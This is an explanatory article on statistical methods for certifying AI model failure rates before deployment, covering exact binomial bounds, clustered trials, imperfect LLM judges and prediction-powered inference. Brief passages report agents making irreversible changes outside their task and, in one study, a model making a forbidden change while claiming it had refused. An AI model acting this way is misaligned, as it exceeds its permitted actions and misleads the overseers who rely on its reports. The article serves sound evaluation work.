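# Finite-sample and asymptotic guarantees in certifying a model for deployment

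## What a certificate says and the two kinds of guarantee behind it

Before an AI model is deployed, someone has to judge from a limited number of trials how often it will fail. Statistical theory can support that judgement with two kinds of guarantee. A *finite-sample guarantee* on error holds at the number of trials actually run, for every distribution in a stated class. An *asymptotic guarantee* holds only in the limit, as the number of trials approaches infinity. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, observe that when researchers publish error bars for language-model evaluations at all, they mostly use asymptotic ones.

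If a language model answers 1,000 test prompts without a failure, the usual textbook interval for its failure rate runs from 0 to 0, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures in a fixed number of independent trials, puts the failure rate below about 0.3%, or one in 334, at 95% confidence. A Bayesian calculation can give almost the same figure, but with a different meaning. If the tester chose the prompts because they were easy to find, none of these figures necessarily applies to the requests that users will send.

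### The parts of a certificate

A certificate states, with a given level of confidence, that a model's failure rate on a named population of uses is below a given threshold. For example, a certificate for a customer-service assistant might state with 95% confidence that the assistant misstates the refund policy in fewer than 0.3% of conversations like last month's when it runs the June weights with the production system prompt and output filter. A certificate therefore specifies an event (misstating the policy), a population (conversations like last month's), a model configuration, a threshold and a confidence level.

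The failure rate is the probability that one trial, drawn from the named population, ends in the event. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for eliciting failures, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, so it is not a property of the model alone. For example, a stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the rate while the model stays the same.

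The threshold is the largest failure rate the decision-maker will accept, and it cannot be derived from data. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set the threshold and the domain of inputs it applies to before testing begins. They object that the EU AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards body NIST both require evidence of safety without giving a number for acceptable risk. In civil aviation, by contrast, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation.

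The confidence level is one minus the permitted probability that the procedure yields a false statement. Notation varies between papers. Levy and Perl write δ for the acceptable failure probability, whereas *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses τ for that threshold and δ for the permitted probability of a false certificate. Its worked case has τ = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.05, so swapping them gives an error of a factor of fifty million.

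### Samples, false certification and power

The sample is the set of trials that a tester runs. Most certification methods require these trials to be *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. A tester can meet this requirement by drawing 1,000 conversations at random from last month's log, putting each one back before the next draw. If the tester instead writes 100 prompts and paraphrases each of them nine times, the trials are not independent, because a model that fails on one phrasing will probably fail on the others.

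Some methods need only *exchangeable* data, meaning data whose joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. Conversations drawn at random from the log without replacement are exchangeable because every order is equally likely. They are not independent, since each draw leaves one fewer conversation in the log. Exchangeable results can still fail to represent what users will get. Suppose a server picks one of two versions of a model at random and sends the whole test to it. The 1,000 results are exchangeable, but they describe only that version, and users may get the other.

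Suppose the threshold is 0.3% and the tester certifies a model only if all 1,000 i.i.d. trials succeed. A model that fails exactly 0.3% of the time passes with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, just under 5%, and worse models pass less often. Passing a model whose failure rate is not below the threshold is a *false certification*, and this rule keeps its probability within the permitted 5%. *Power* is the probability that a model that is safe enough passes. This rule often rejects such models. A model with a failure rate of 0.1%, a third of the threshold, passes only 37% of the time, while a model at 0.01% passes 90% of the time. If the threshold were 0.05%, the model at 0.1% would no longer be safe enough, and its 37% chance of passing would be a probability of false certification.

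*Available Guardrails* (2026) separates the same two properties under the names validity, which is whether the error bound holds, and availability, which is whether finite data can produce a pass at all. A tester can always achieve validity simply by failing every model. The number of trials matters because more trials increase power at a fixed risk of false certification.

### What "in the limit" leaves out

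According to the law of large numbers, the observed share of failures settles on the true failure rate as i.i.d. trials accumulate. The central limit theorem (CLT) adds the shape of the remaining error. If X₁, …, Xₙ are i.i.d. with mean μ and finite variance σ², and X̄ₙ is their average, then as n grows

√n (X̄ₙ − μ) → Normal(0, σ²) in distribution.

For pass/fail data, X is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, μ is the failure rate p, and σ² is p(1 − p). Replacing the unknown p with the observed failure rate p̂ gives the textbook 95% interval, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). With no failures, p̂ is 0 and the interval shrinks to the single point 0, which is why it seemed to prove the model perfect.

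Neither theorem specifies a sample size. The Berry–Esseen theorem partly helps by bounding the distance between the true distribution of the scaled average and the normal curve. For n pass/fail trials with a small failure rate p, the bound is roughly 0.47/√(np), so it depends on the expected number of failures, np. The bound falls to one percentage point at about 2,250 trials if the model fails half the time, and at about 2.25 million if it fails once in a thousand. The true distance may be that small with fewer trials, but the tester cannot choose a sample size from the bound without knowing p, which the test is supposed to measure.

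The *coverage* of an interval is the probability that it contains the true value. For any fixed failure rate, the coverage of the 95% CLT interval approaches 95% as the number of trials n grows, but no single n is large enough for every failure rate. A model with failure rate 1/n, such as one in a thousand when n is 1,000, has no failures in about 37% of runs of n trials. The CLT interval then contains only zero, so it misses the true rate.

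Waudby-Smith, Kennedy and Ramdas (2023), in *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference*, note informally that the classical CLT holds for one distribution at a time, so the asymptotics may be "kicking in" arbitrarily late. *Testing Sign Agreement* (2026) gives the counterpart for hypothesis tests. A test can have the right error rate in the limit for each fixed distribution and still exceed that rate at every sample size along some sequence of distributions.

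*Can we have it all?* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2025) sets out the possible guarantees formally. The table gives three of them, where 1 − α is the confidence level.

| Guarantee | Condition on coverage | What follows for 1,000 trials at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic, pointwise | For each distribution separately, coverage is at least 1 − α in the limit | Nothing definite |
| Asymptotic, uniform | The worst coverage over the whole class is at least 1 − α in the limit | Nothing definite until someone works out how fast the limit arrives |
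| Finite-sample | Coverage is at least 1 − α at every n, for every distribution in the class | Coverage is at least 95% |

### A guarantee at every sample size

The 0.3% bound for the clean run is a finite-sample result. It comes directly from the binomial distribution, without a normal approximation. A bound computed this way is as valid after 20 trials as after 20,000, though it is far higher after 20.

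Derumigny and colleagues prove that for pass/fail data no confidence set is both valid at every sample size and uniformly exact in the limit, where exact means that coverage equals 95%. If n is fixed and the failure rate falls towards zero, almost every sample has no failures, so the tester almost always reports the same interval. Coverage is therefore near 100% if that interval contains the true rate and near 0% if it does not. A method whose coverage never drops below 95% must then exceed 95% at some failure rates, so the tester needs more trials or loses power.

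The guarantee also depends on the "stated class", which can be too broad for a useful interval to exist. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents a classical result, the Bahadur–Savage theorem, which shows that if outcomes can be arbitrarily large in both directions, any interval for the mean that is valid for every distribution with a finite mean has infinite expected length. So a tester who measures gains and losses in money, for instance, has to state a limit on them or make some other assumption. Asymptotic methods can often do without known limits, which Waudby-Smith and colleagues count as an advantage. This advantage matters little for certifying a failure rate, because a pass/fail outcome is always 0 or 1 and so its limits are already known.

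Sometimes a guarantee covers a narrower class of distributions than it appears to. In their abstract, Levy and Perl promise "a definitive, auditable upper bound" on a system's failure rate. Their tool, RoMA, makes many small random changes to an input and records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. If those scores do not follow a normal curve, RoMA transforms them to fit one more closely, then uses the curve to calculate the failure probability. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption is the method's main limitation and does not hold everywhere. The result depends heavily on this assumption when failures are rare, because it comes from the far tail of the curve, where the tester has few observations or none. The bound may still be a good estimate, but it does not hold for every distribution of scores.

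*SIFT* (2026) certifies the error rate of a model that may decline some cases. Its bound is valid for any size of calibration set (the held-out data used to set the bound), and it sensibly requires results that use a normal approximation instead to be called asymptotic.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure. If testers repeated the whole test many times with fresh trials, at most 5% of the repetitions would end in a false statement. This does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% probability of being safe enough.

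Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, describe the "fundamental confidence fallacy": inferring that if a procedure's intervals contain the true value 50% of the time, a particular interval has a 50% chance of containing it. They illustrate the error with a deliberately silly example. A researcher takes two observations from a continuous population and reports the interval containing all real numbers if the first is larger than the second, and the empty interval otherwise. This is a valid 50% confidence procedure for the mean, since half of its intervals contain it. But nobody should give a reported interval a 50% chance of being right, because anyone can see whether it contains the mean. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals, had already ruled out such after-the-fact probabilities. The systematic review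 *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that the misreading persists even among people with long experience and substantial education.

The mistake can be serious in certification. Suppose developers submit 1,000 different models to the zero-failure test above, with its 0.3% threshold. Of these, 990 fail 0.4% of the time and should not pass, while the other 10 fail 0.01% of the time and should. Each bad model has a 1.8% chance of a clean run, so about 18 of them pass, along with about 9 of the good ones. False certificates come from only about 18 of the 1,000 tests, well within the permitted 5%, but they make up two thirds of the roughly 27 certificates issued.

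A Bayesian posterior attaches a probability to this particular model because it combines the data with a prior, a distribution for the failure rate before the test. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%, while a prior that matches the 1,000 submitted models gives about 33%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) describes the Bayesian guarantee as coherence given the prior, meaning that the probabilities are consistent with one another but only as good as the statistical model and prior used to compute them.

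### Too few trials, or the wrong trials

A certificate can fail because the sample is too small for the claim. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of one in a thousand would get through the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, without a harmful answer 59% of the time. A clean result is therefore very weak evidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. Finite-sample methods deal with this problem by limiting the claim to what the data support. For 520 clean trials, the exact upper bound on the harm rate at 95% confidence is 0.57%.

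A certificate can also fail because the trials came from the wrong distribution, and the same methods don't help with that. Kaur's argument needs only a small region of inputs on which the model always fails. Suppose that region makes up one in 100,000 of the test distribution and half of what users send. A thousand test prompts will miss the region 99% of the time. When they do, the exact bound will be 0.3%, but the failure rate in deployment will be at least 50%. Running ten million trials would not fix this. The tester would find around a hundred failures and report a rate near one in 100,000, which is correct only for the test distribution.

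The bound in this example is valid throughout, but it covers only the distribution that supplied the trials. To extend it to deployment, the tester has to state a separate assumption linking that distribution to the deployment distribution and defend it on other grounds.

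## Defining the failure, the population and the trial

### Deriving the threshold from expected use

A decision-maker can set the threshold by dividing the acceptable number of failures by the expected number of uses. If an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day and ten failures a day are acceptable, the threshold is one in a million. A threshold of one in 10,000 would allow about 1,000 failures a day. The zero-failure test needs about 3 million trials for a threshold of one in a million, compared with about 30,000 for one in 10,000. If use doubles after launch, a model with the same failure rate fails twice as often, so the threshold has to allow for growth.

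The acceptable number of failures depends on what a failure does. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that some failures of AI agents (systems that act through software tools) are benign, such as a result in the wrong format, while others delete production databases. A company might tolerate 1,000 badly formatted replies a day but not a single deleted database, so it needs to define each kind of failure as a separate event with its own threshold.

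The failure rate also depends on whether a use is a message, a conversation or a multi-step campaign. If a conversation has ten messages, a failure rate of one in 10,000 per message can mean one in 1,000 per conversation. A count of failures also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, counted the runs in which an agent made an irreversible change outside its task. One run counted only once even though the agent reassigned 189 customer-service cases that it should have left alone.

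### These questions or questions like these

The same test results can support claims about two different populations. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

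The two need different intervals. Suppose a test has J questions, the tester runs the model K times on each, and pⱼ is the probability that the model fails question j. If those J questions are the whole population, the observed failure rate has variance

average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (JK).

If the questions are a random sample from a larger population, the variance is

average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (JK) + variance of pⱼ / J,

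where the average and the variance of pⱼ now run over the larger population. Extra runs shrink the first term but not the second, because they add no new questions.

For example, suppose a model always fails 100 of 1,000 questions and never fails the other 900. One run gives its failure rate on the benchmark, 10%, with no sampling error. For the larger population of questions, the usual 95% interval for the failure rate is about 8.1% to 11.9%, and a thousand more runs on the same questions would not narrow it.

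Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. In the GPQA-Diamond results published with NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the larger population. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, suits generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

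A certificate about future uses needs the generalized version, and even that may not be enough. Benchmark writers rarely draw their questions at random from a list, so "questions similar to those in the benchmark" describes a population that nobody has sampled from. Random draws from a log of real conversations avoid this problem. If the tester runs the model once on each, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution exactly, however much the conversations vary in difficulty, so the exact bound applies.

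### What a mixed model adds and what it assumes

Keller and colleagues also estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a regression that gives each question its own difficulty. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) writes out a model of this kind for an experiment in which language models answered yes/no questions about 200 scientific papers. The probability p of a given answer from model i to question j about paper k satisfies

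log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βᵢ + γⱼ + rₖ, with rₖ ~ Normal(0, σ²).

Here α is a baseline, βᵢ is the effect of the language model and γⱼ is the effect of the question. The effect of the paper, rₖ, is a *random effect*, which the analyst treats as a draw from a normal distribution. In the NIST version, the random effects are the difficulties of the benchmark questions.

The regression pools information across models and questions, so it can give narrower intervals than a plain average. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models scored about 83% on average. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each question in the table task, but their scores varied more from question to question.

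In return, the analyst must assume that effects add up on the log-odds scale, that question difficulties are normally distributed, and that answers are independent once the model and question are fixed. NIST acknowledges that GLMMs need more assumptions than plain averages, but adds that GLMMs provide ways to check some of them.

The normal curve matters most when failures are rare. Suppose the log-odds of failure on a typical question are −7, which is a failure probability of 0.09%. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, the average failure rate over all questions is about 0.15%. If the standard deviation is 2, the average is about 0.59%, because a few very hard questions cause most of the failures. These cases are very hard to distinguish using a test with few failures.

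Analysts also often compute the intervals with large-sample formulas. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, fits a GLMM with a random effect for each prompt and reports Wald intervals, which rely on a normal approximation. When a test has no failures, the best-fitting log-odds diverge to minus infinity and a Wald interval is useless. GLMMs are therefore a good tool for benchmarks on which models often fail, but a poor one for certifying a model after a safety test with no failures.

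### Counting independent trials

Paraphrases of one prompt are not independent trials, so they add less information than the same number of independent trials would. For example, a tester who writes 50 templates with 20 paraphrases each and sees no failures in the 1,000 trials has weaker evidence of a low failure rate than one who sees no failures in 1,000 independent trials.

The standard correction uses the within-template correlation ρ, also known as the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if the outcome on one paraphrase gives no information about the others from its template, and 1 if all of them always share one outcome. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, sets out the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average. For clusters of m trials it is

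1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 95 independent trials. If there are no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3.1%, ten times the 0.3% that the tester would report by ignoring the templates.

| Within-template correlation | Design effect | Effective trials | 95% upper bound after no failures |
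|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 5.8% |

Corrections of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, measured a within-prompt correlation of 0.258 with 20 responses per prompt. Its 2,400 responses were therefore equivalent to about 407 independent responses.

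The 3.1% figure is an approximation. The design effect describes the variance of an average, but the zero-failure bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures, which the correlation alone does not determine. Kaur calls putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula a heuristic, and recommends instead a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.5, this model gives a bound of about 1.7%. But if most templates never fail and the rest fail about half the time, the correlation is also 0.5 and the bound is about 3.0%.

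A more serious difficulty is that a test with no failures gives no information about whether failures cluster, so the tester has to take ρ from other models or other tests. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for grouped questions, do not help, because they estimate the clustering from how scores differ from their average and are zero when every score is the same. Even when there are failures, having few clusters makes it harder to get accurate intervals. Anglin's simulations of texts grouped by author show that accurate intervals need an adjustment to the degrees of freedom as well as to the sample size.

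A tester can avoid estimating ρ by treating each template as one trial, which fails if any of its paraphrases fails. After 50 templates with no failures, the exact 95% upper bound is 5.8%. This finite-sample guarantee holds for any dependence within templates, provided that the tester drew the templates independently from the named population. No method can guarantee a smaller upper bound without an assumption about that dependence. A model that always fails on 5% of templates would pass all 50 with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, so a tester who reported "below 5%" after every clean test would be wrong more often than 95% confidence allows.

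This rule discards information once failures appear, because a template with one failure in 20 counts the same as a template with 20 failures. The tester can instead record each template's average failure rate, a number between 0 and 1. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) gives finite-sample intervals for the mean of such numbers, and the intervals are narrower when the averages vary little. But the best remedy is usually to write more templates. A thousand independent templates with one phrasing each would bring the bound back to 0.3%.

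### Agents that fail on some runs

Repeated runs of an agent raise the same problem when they share a task. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, published in August 2026, Khurdi ran nine models on 20 business-software tasks, repeating each task at least eight times, for a total of 2,128 runs. Each run started from a fresh copy of the database, and a program compared the database before and after the run to find any damage.

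No model damaged the database on every run of any task. The task that produced damage in every model family required an agent to wait for a committee's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of its 32 runs on this task. At that rate, a single run misses the problem 84% of the time, and an auditor needs about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Across the 13 damaging pairs of model and task in the development set, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time on average. For three models that Khurdi had held back, the average was 57.5%, but it came from only five pairs, fewer than the eight the study plan required.

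Khurdi designed the tasks to produce intermittent damage, so these figures do not estimate how common it is in ordinary use. They also do not rule out tasks elsewhere that are certain to fail. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent on 32 test scenarios, of which 15 passed every time, 16 gave mixed results and one failed every time. Failure in that study meant not finishing the task, which is different from causing damage.

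Sampling randomness explains some of the variation, since Khurdi used a temperature of 0.6, at which a model's word choice is partly random. Lowering the temperature does not remove all of the variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a set of software-repair tasks. The score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

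Khurdi concludes that pre-deployment audits of tasks cannot certify an agent that takes actions. This is right if the aim is to clear individual tasks after one run each, but too strong for a certificate about an average failure rate. Suppose one task in 100 damages data in 15.6% of runs and the others never do. The overall failure rate is 0.156%, and a tester who runs 2,000 independently drawn tasks once each will see about three damaging runs. Most of the dangerous tasks in the sample will show no damage, but the estimate of the overall rate will still be unbiased.

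Repeated runs are useful for finding where an agent fails. According to Princeton's comment, developers can fix or block tasks that an agent always fails, but they can't do this if it fails unpredictably. Repeats add less to a certificate because runs of the same task are correlated. Khurdi measured a within-task correlation of 0.21 for damage, so 16 runs of one task count as about four independent trials.

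### When the scorer misses failures

So far each trial has had a known outcome. In practice another language model, the *judge*, often decides whether a response was a failure, and a certificate based on its verdicts covers only the failures that it flags. Let p be the real failure rate, d the rate at which the judge flags responses, and s its *sensitivity*, the share of real failures that it flags. Since the judge flags at least the fraction s of the failures, d is at least sp, and so

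p ≤ d / s.

If 1,000 trials produce no flags, the 95% upper bound on d is 0.3%. If the judge catches half of all failures, the bound on the real failure rate is 0.6%, and if it catches a tenth, the bound is 3%.

A judge can agree with humans at a high rate and still have low sensitivity. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, but 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe responses that it called safe. The set contained 112 unsafe responses, so the judge missed about 12% of them. On a test set with very few unsafe responses, a judge could miss all of them and still agree with humans on almost every response.

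The tester also has to allow for uncertainty about s. One finite-sample method splits the permitted 5% error equally between the bounds on s and d. With 99 of 112 failures caught, s is at least 81% at 97.5% confidence. With no flags in 1,000 trials, d is at most 0.37% at 97.5% confidence. Both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence, and dividing the upper bound on d by the lower bound on s gives an upper bound of about 0.45% on the real failure rate.

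This calculation assumes that the judge would be just as good at spotting the tested model's failures as it was with the 112 in the labelled set. There are several reasons to doubt that:

- Sensitivity depends on the kind of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance, and better at spotting overt harms such as violence.
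- Judges can be better at grading one model than another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judge quality on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 and 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5. Reusing one model's correction for another can even reverse which of them appears more accurate.
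- The evidence of a failure may be missing from what the judge reads. In 12 of 16 runs of Khurdi's approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change while declaring that it had refused. A judge that read only the transcript would have counted these runs as safe, so its sensitivity would have been close to zero.

### Correcting for false alarms

Judges also flag harmless responses. If f is the share of harmless responses that a judge flags, then

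d = sp + f(1 − p).

Solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, (d − f) / (s − f), which comes from epidemiology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's sampling error only for large samples. With few labels, the estimator can give impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it with only three human-labelled items usable for estimating one of the judge's error rates, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

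*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to certify models. It converts a threshold τ on real failures into a threshold f + (s − f)τ on flagged ones, then lowers the second threshold to allow for uncertainty in s and f. The control of false certification is described as finite-sample in the abstract, but it is asymptotic, because the theorem allows the permitted error plus a term that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample sizes, and gives no numerical value for that term. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be poor when failures are rare, and suggest using exact binomial bounds then.

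The GPT-4o-mini judge shows how hard those cases are. It wrongly flagged one of 88 safe responses, so f is about 1.1%. It would flag about 1.14% of responses from a perfect model and 1.40% from a model whose failure rate is at a threshold of 0.3%. The test has to detect this gap of 0.26 percentage points, but the standard error of f from 88 responses is about 1.1 points. A simple remedy is to have people check every flagged response, which removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed failures to bound.

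### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach avoids estimating sensitivity. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, uses a random sample of human labels to measure the judge's average error and subtracts that error from the judge's result on a much larger set. The estimate is

(judge's failure rate on N unlabelled trials) − (average of judge's verdict minus human label on n labelled trials).

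Suppose a judge flags 2.4% of 100,000 conversations as failures. People label 1,000 more, drawn at random from the same population, and find 30 failures. The judge flags 20 of these 1,000, 18 of them correctly. Its rate on the labelled sample is 2.0%, which is 1.0 point below the human rate of 3.0%, so the corrected estimate is 2.4% + 1.0% = 3.4%. The usual 95% interval runs from about 2.7% to 4.1%, compared with 1.9% to 4.1% from the human labels alone. Bias in the judge, in either direction, doesn't bias the estimate as long as the labelled conversations are a random sample. The correction fails if people label only the cases that look doubtful.

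Some versions of PPI are asymptotic, including the main algorithms in the original paper, which use the central limit theorem. But the paper's general theorem combines an interval for the judge's error with an interval for the judge's average verdict, and the combined interval is valid at every sample size if both of those intervals are. An appendix gives finite-sample versions for bounded data, which include pass/fail outcomes.

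PPI++, a later refinement, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts seem uninformative, and its developers said it always improves on human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only asymptotically. With few labels, the estimate of the weight is noisy and can make the result worse. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between judge and human scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. With 27 labels, this threshold is 0.2. Intervals also tend to be too narrow if the tester uses the same labels to choose the weight and to compute the estimate.

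Simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggest that corrected tests can keep their error rates close to the intended level with small labelled samples, though the accompanying software does not report results from fewer than 15 labels. Tests on raw judge scores did much worse. For most measures of agreement on rating-scale data, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement between judge and humans was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect".

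Even the finite-sample versions save little human work when failures are very rare. If people label 1,000 random conversations and find no failure that the judge missed, the rate of missed failures could still be as high as 0.3%. They would get the same bound without a judge if they labeled 1,000 conversations and found no failures. To certify a lower rate without more labels, the tester has to assume something about the failures the judge misses.

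## Where normal-approximation intervals fail

### The standard interval at low failure rates

Statisticians call the textbook 95% interval, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), the standard interval or the Wald interval. The formula uses the observed failure rate, p̂, to estimate the standard error as well, so a test with no failures gives an interval of zero width.

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and a tester runs 50 trials. The probability of no failures is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, and the 95% normal-approximation interval is then the single point 0, which misses the true rate. With one to four failures the interval contains 1%, and five or more failures almost never happen. The interval therefore contains the true rate only 39.5% of the time.

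If a tester uses the normal-approximation interval to certify models, running fewer trials can make a bad model more likely to pass. Suppose a model passes whenever the upper end of its interval is below a 1% failure rate. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time then passes a 50-trial test 60.5% of the time, a 10-trial test 90% of the time and a one-trial test 99% of the time.

More trials do not remove the problem, because coverage converges to 95% at each fixed failure rate but not uniformly across rates. If the true rate is c/n, the tester expects c failures in n trials. The probability of seeing none is (1 − c/n)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᶜ, so coverage is at most about 1 − e⁻ᶜ for any n. With c = 0.5, the limit is 39%, both for 50 trials on a model that fails once in 100 and for 50,000 trials on a model that fails once in 100,000.

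Coverage can also be poor when a test with no failures is unlikely. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives the coverage for a true failure rate of 0.5%. Coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the upper end of the interval for exactly one failure, which happens about 15% of the time, falls from 0.5006% to 0.4997%, so that interval no longer contains the true rate. Coverage drops again at 954 and 1,279 trials, when the intervals for two and three failures, respectively, begin to miss the true rate.

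Textbooks usually warn about low rates. A common rule allows the standard interval if np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or at least 10 in stricter versions. A tester cannot check this rule without knowing p. The rule is also too lenient. Brown and colleagues show that for large n, coverage can fall to 87% with at least five expected failures and to 90.5% with at least ten.

### Berry–Esseen for rare events

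In its general form, the Berry–Esseen theorem applies to i.i.d. variables X₁, …, Xₙ with mean μ, standard deviation σ and third absolute moment ρ = E|X − μ|³. It states that the distribution function of √n(X̄ₙ − μ)/σ differs from that of the standard normal by at most

Cρ / (σ³√n)

at every point, where C can be 0.4748. For pass/fail trials this becomes

0.4748 (p² + (1 − p)²) / √(np(1 − p)).

For 50 trials at a failure rate of 1%, the bound is 0.66, so the theorem allows an error of up to 66 percentage points. The true error is also large. The chance of zero failures is 60.5%, so the distribution function of the number of failures jumps by 60.5 points at zero. The normal distribution function is continuous, so it must be wrong by at least half the jump, about 30 points, on at least one side of it.

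The same argument works for any test. When np is large and p is small, the biggest jump is about 0.4/√(np), so the error is at least about 0.2/√(np), compared with the theorem's upper limit of about 0.47/√(np). A sharper proof could lower the constant, but the error would still depend on the expected number of failures. The theorem also assumes that the tester knows σ, but the standard interval has to estimate it. This adds another error, which shrinks the interval to zero width when the test finds no failures.

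For rare failures, a Poisson distribution with mean np is a much better approximation than the normal. At any sample size, a probability calculated from the Poisson is off by at most p, the failure rate. For a model that fails once in a thousand trials on average, that is at most 0.1 percentage points.

### How CLT error bars became the advice

The standard interval became common advice for language-model evaluation for good reasons. When Evan Miller of Anthropic published *Adding Error Bars to Evals* in November 2024, developers usually bolded the highest score without testing whether its lead exceeded the noise. Miller proposed treating benchmark questions as random draws from a large unseen population and reporting a CLT standard error with every score. If there are many questions, the same formula works for any score with finite variance, including fractional ones.

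Much of Miller's advice concerns mistakes that matter more than the choice of interval. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34 points when he allowed for the grouping and 0.44 when he did not. He also recommended comparing two models question by question, since both tend to find the same questions hard. In his example, where the scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the difference by a third. He calculated that a benchmark needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, so he suggested that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

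The standard interval works well on tests of that size with middling scores. For a model that answers 65.5% of 5,000 questions correctly, that interval is 64.2% to 66.8%, and the more reliable Wilson interval, described below, is the same to one decimal place. Safety tests, however, are often smaller, and the tester hopes for a failure rate near zero.

### Simulations with small tests

Bowyer and colleagues objected to this practice in 2025, pointing out that tests of advanced abilities are expensive to write and often have only tens or hundreds of questions. On a 15-question mathematics competition, for example, the standard intervals had zero width for some models and extended below 0% or above 100% for others.

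Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, was measured for each type of interval on simulated tests with known true performance levels. Each setting used 100 true performance levels drawn at random. For each level, 200 test results were generated at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, giving 80,000 tests per setting.

| Setting | How they generated the data | Intervals that covered too rarely | What they recommend |
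|---|---|---|---|
| One model, independent questions | One accuracy, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 | CLT, bootstrap | Wilson or Beta posterior |
| One model, grouped questions | A separate accuracy for each group, scattered around the model's own | CLT, with or without a correction for grouping | Bayesian model that includes the groups |
| Two models, separate questions | Two independent accuracies | CLT | Bayesian interval for the difference or odds ratio |
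| Two models, same questions | Two accuracies with correlated answers | All the non-Bayesian methods tested | Bayesian model of the pairs |

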